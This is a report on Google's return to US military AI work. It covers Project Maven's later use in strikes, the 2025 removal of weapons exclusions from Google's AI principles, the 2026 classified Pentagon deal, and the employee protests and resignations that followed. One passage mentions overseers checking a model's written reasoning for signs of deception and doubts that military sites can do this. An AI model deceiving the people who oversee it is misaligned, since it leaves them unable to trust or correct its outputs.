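The charge that did Google the most political damage was that it was helping China's military while refusing to help America's. Google was opening an AI centre in Beijing, and under China's policy of "civil-military fusion" the army has ties with every major company and university. Work said that whatever the Beijing centre did was "going to be used by the military", and that he was not hearing the same employees complain about it.

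Gen. Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, went further at a Senate hearing on 14 March 2019. He first said that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefitting the Chinese military", then called it "more of a direct benefit". The acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan (not the Shanahan who directed Maven), was more careful. He said he had not "heard the word refuse" from Google but saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs", according to the transcript that Senator Hawley's office published as *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing "Direct Benefit"* (2019).

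Dunford did not name any Google technology in that exchange. A week later he described how he thought the transfer happened. He said a company doing business in China typically has to accept a Communist Party cell, through which its intellectual property reaches the army (Defense One, 2019).

A Google spokesperson said in Fox News' *Top US defense officials slam Google for its work with China*, "We are not working with the Chinese military." This did not address Dunford's concern about what happened to the work afterwards. Pichai went to Washington on 27 March to meet Dunford and also met President Donald Trump, who had accused Google of helping China's military but not America's. Fortune (2019) reported that Trump then tweeted that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. military, not the Chinese Military".

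Walker gave a fuller reply that November, when he appeared on stage with Jack Shanahan. He said Google had limited its Chinese operations to advertising and open-source research, and that leaving Maven was "a decision focused on a discrete contract". If the research was open, as he said, China's army could have read it wherever Google did it, though a centre in Beijing could still help to train Chinese engineers. The complaint about double standards was also weaker by then, because Google's employees had bitterly criticised the company for developing a censored search service for China. Even if Google's work in China did help the Chinese army, that would be a reason to stop that work, and would not show that the employees were wrong about Maven.

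### Maven without Google

Shanahan told ITIF that four startups were under contract to Maven before Google joined. After Google left, Microsoft and Amazon appear to have taken on some of the work. Carnevale's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* describes the contracts that suggest this, which the researcher Jack Poulson found. The main beneficiary was Palantir, a data-analysis company whose staff called the project "Tron", according to The Next Web (2019). Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines the AI's detections with other intelligence on a single map. Morris reported that an Army contract for the system was worth $480 million through 2029. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By then the system had more than 20,000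 users. In Ukraine's war with Russia, an American army corps used it to pass along as many as 267 possible targets in a day. A user can now select a target that the AI has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons available and order the strike from the same screen. Gen. Chris Donahue, who had commanded that corps, agreed that Maven was a weapons system, and it would be hard to argue that the weapons exclusion in Google's 2018 AI Principles would allow this version.

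In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, but US officials had told reporters that the causes included outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that nobody had adequately updated the military's record of the site after it changed.

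The extent of the software's responsibility is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon's unpublished investigation found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. All three could be right, because software that works as designed can recommend a school if its records are out of date, and a person can approve the recommendation without noticing. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that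 in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

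## Google's return to military work, October 2018 to December 2026

Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, in October 2018. A spokesperson said the company could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and lacked security certifications required for parts of the contract. The missing certifications were probably enough on their own to rule Google out, since the Pentagon wanted one supplier for everything, including classified data. The spokesperson also said Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if several companies could have shared it, so its executives evidently thought the principles allowed some of the work. Employees had influenced both reasons, since their protest had led to the principles and the nine engineers had refused to build the air gap.

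The Pentagon chose Microsoft for JEDI, and Amazon sued. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in favour of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that several companies could share. Google bid and won a share of the $9 billion contract in December 2022, according to The Next Web. Google's weapons exclusion was still in force, but it had never covered ordinary computing power.

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California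 to demand that the company drop the contract. Google fired 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the organisers' count. It had answered the Maven petition with debates and question sessions. A sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, but staff had now seen that they could be fired for protesting over a military customer.

The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*, which cites Time magazine. Their particular grievance was that Google was now selling DeepMind's models through Google Cloud, which had military customers. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out any use of its technology "for military or intelligence purposes", according to a statement by its co-founder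 Demis Hassabis quoted in Transformer. In 2018 the laboratory had also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The revision of 4 February 2025

Google deleted the weapons exclusion on 4 February 2025, along with the other three exclusions in its 2018 list. Its current principles page has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the first, Google undertakes to develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 version weighed benefits and risks in a similar way, but it excluded weapons whatever the benefits. Under the second heading, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google used much the same phrase about international law in 2018 as a ground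 for refusing projects, but following those principles is now one of the aims of its oversight.

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change on the company's blog. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security".

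Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind after the change, answers the argument about democracies in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that America must compete with China in military AI, but replies that Google could still supply some uses, such as missile defence, and refuse others. The 2018 principles had allowed a good deal of military work, so Hassabis and Manyika's case for cooperating with governments did not by itself require Google to drop the exclusion.

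Hassabis later told DeepMind staff that nothing about the principles had changed. He may have meant that Google still reviewed projects for their benefits and harms, but the company had given up its commitment to refuse certain projects. Turner objected that a promise to weigh each case as it comes up is not a principle, because it rules nothing out in advance.

### From GenAI.mil to the April letter

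In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that made Google's Gemini chatbot available to all defence personnel. In March 2026 it added Gemini agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for a workforce of three million. The agents started on unclassified networks, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Bloomberg that "then we'll get to classified and top secret" (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026).

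The Pentagon wanted looser terms as well as wider access. In a memo of 9 January, it gave its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so in late February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI also announced its own deal with the Pentagon in late February.

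At DeepMind, Turner was trying to keep Google from following. He thought executives would ignore a hundred departing engineers but might listen to a few researchers who were hard to replace, above all Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. With friends, Turner gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean later signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the Google signatures on the brief had added to some officials' worries. They remembered 2018 and feared Google might back out again.

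Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules in his own time. The draft would have barred targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people. It would also have created a review body to advise on contracts, and a yearly report telling all AI staff when executives had overruled that body. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a decision. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, but thinks Google could then have refused the deal.

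On 27 April more than 600 employees, mostly from DeepMind and Google Cloud, published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, disclose Google's existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board with employee members. More than 18 signatories held senior posts, up to vice president, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The signatories opposed all classified work because they believed harmful uses on a classified network could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set.

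A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. (The reporter is not Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned in 2018.) Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, so 600 signatures represented roughly 0.3% of staff and 1,000 about 0.5%. The 2018 letter had reached between 4% and 7%. The proportion was probably much higher within DeepMind, which has only a few thousand people.

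### What the agreement allows

Google signed at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information broke the news the next day. Google confirmed that it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The wording that lawyers have analysed comes from The Information's source, and Reuters could not verify it. A second source told Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that the agreement covered "all lawful use". The Reuters summary that The Jerusalem Post carried gives four main terms:

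- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The AI "should not be used for" two purposes, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (which include software that picks targets), without "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

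The first term makes the law the limit, and the law permits much of what the employees feared. US law does not ban autonomous weapons. Several statutes and the Fourth Amendment restrict surveillance of Americans, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, that could amount to mass surveillance.

The Information reported that Google had itself proposed language on surveillance and weapons during the negotiations. But "should not" is weaker than "must not", and experts said that the clause places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The clause also does not define "appropriate". The word "domestic" excludes people abroad, and the ambiguous grammar means that the condition about human oversight might apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If so, the clause would not apply even to domestic mass surveillance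 that was under human oversight.

Suppose an officer asks Gemini to pick 20 likely targets from a day's intelligence reports, then approves each in a few seconds. The first term allows this if the strikes are lawful. The Pentagon can say the officer provided appropriate oversight, and Google cannot overrule it. If a safety filter blocks the request, the Pentagon can ask Google to change the filter. Under the 2018 principles, Google would at least have had to explain why choosing targets did not "directly facilitate" injury. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human consideration, because otherwise an operator may approve targets without evaluating them.

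Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, compared the deal with OpenAI's. He said OpenAI seemed to have obtained some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and Google had not. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. But Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine those assurances.

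#### Google's defence

A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended military work in a memo to staff on 28 April. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan complained that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and that many colleagues had not heard of it.

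The Pentagon argued more generally that the military should be free to use commercial AI for anything legal. The democratic case for this is that voters can remove the politicians who write the laws but not Google's executives. That case would be stronger if Congress had legislated on military AI, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from doing so.

Google's best evidence that it still had limits was its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It had left in February after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Turner accepts that this shows the review can stop a project. But the reviewers knew what that project was for. Under the classified agreement, the Pentagon can put Gemini to a new use without proposing a project to Google, so the reviewers may have nothing to examine.

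Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would have "only API access". With an ordinary API, the provider can check requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Google would instead install the model on isolated government servers that send nothing back, since isolation is normal for classified systems. Overseers can look for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but he worries that a military data centre might have nobody trained to do this.

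The DeepMind researcher said today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried that the deal would set the terms for later, more capable systems.

### Departures and the UK union campaign

Employees left one at a time over several months. In June René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned over the deal, saying that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". When Turner published his account on 15 July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left because of the deal. Andreas Kirsch, then still a research scientist at DeepMind, had said he was "incredibly ashamed". In his essay "Trust is not Governance", Kirsch, like Turner, doubted that Hassabis's place among the decision-makers had achieved much.

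Dean left in August to found a startup. Turner welcomed this as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October over military work. One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on routing power through electricity grids. She objected to Google's contracts with the United States and Israel, and had stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". The BBC found others who had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The known total still appears smaller than the dozen or so who resigned in spring 2018.

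The October resignations prompted UK colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found a clause forbidding them to disparage Google for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google said in November it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had removed it for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and the researchers wanted Google to amend those too. They had good reason, because a company can reverse a statement about enforcement more easily than a signed amendment. UK law protects some whistleblowing whatever a contract says, but criticism of a lawful military deal might not qualify.

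Other UK staff tried to organise through unions. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, Fortune (2026) reported. They hoped to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. The article described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, so even a recognised union might have no formal say over military contracts. In November another union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's UK staff at work, Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported.

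### Why the protest did not stop the deal

Laura Nolan, who had left over Maven, blamed the job market first, telling Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and that companies now hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. This probably explains much of the silence among ordinary engineers. It explains less about the leading AI researchers, because rival laboratories were still competing for them. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that several had left for competitors. But a researcher who moved to OpenAI or xAI would join a company with a similar Pentagon deal. Turner left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

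Google had also made it harder to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, where the 2018 campaign had begun. But some channels remained. In February, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart to Turner's message on a DeepMind discussion channel, and he used the reactions to find people for his petition. The closures may have limited the protest's spread beyond DeepMind and Google Cloud more than they limited organising within them, particularly as Google did not announce the agreement internally.

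Military work was also harder to refuse with Gemini than with Maven. In 2018 Google was customising software for Maven, and engineers could refuse to build what the Pentagon needed. Gemini was already a commercial product, so nearly everyone who improved it also improved what the military would use. Researchers could leave in protest, but they had no separate military project to turn down.

Executives could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for classified networks. Google's managers had argued in 2018 that someone else would do the work if Google didn't. By 2026 that was largely true, and the Pentagon could have managed without Gemini. A refusal would therefore have done less for the employees' cause than in 2018, and would have lost Google more business to its rivals.

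Anthropic's experience showed that a company that refused could lose much more than one contract. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. A federal judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April. But Google had many government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about, and Turner had warned managers that these would push it towards signing. He still considers the decision a choice, arguing that a refusal by a company of Google's size might have encouraged others to resist.

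The threat of retaliation and the rivals' agreements probably influenced Google's executives most. Layoffs and closed forums help explain why so few employees signed the petition, though a larger one might not have changed the outcome. Turner's plan to rely on a few irreplaceable people remains untested, because there is no public evidence that Dean or anyone else of his standing threatened to resign before Google signed.
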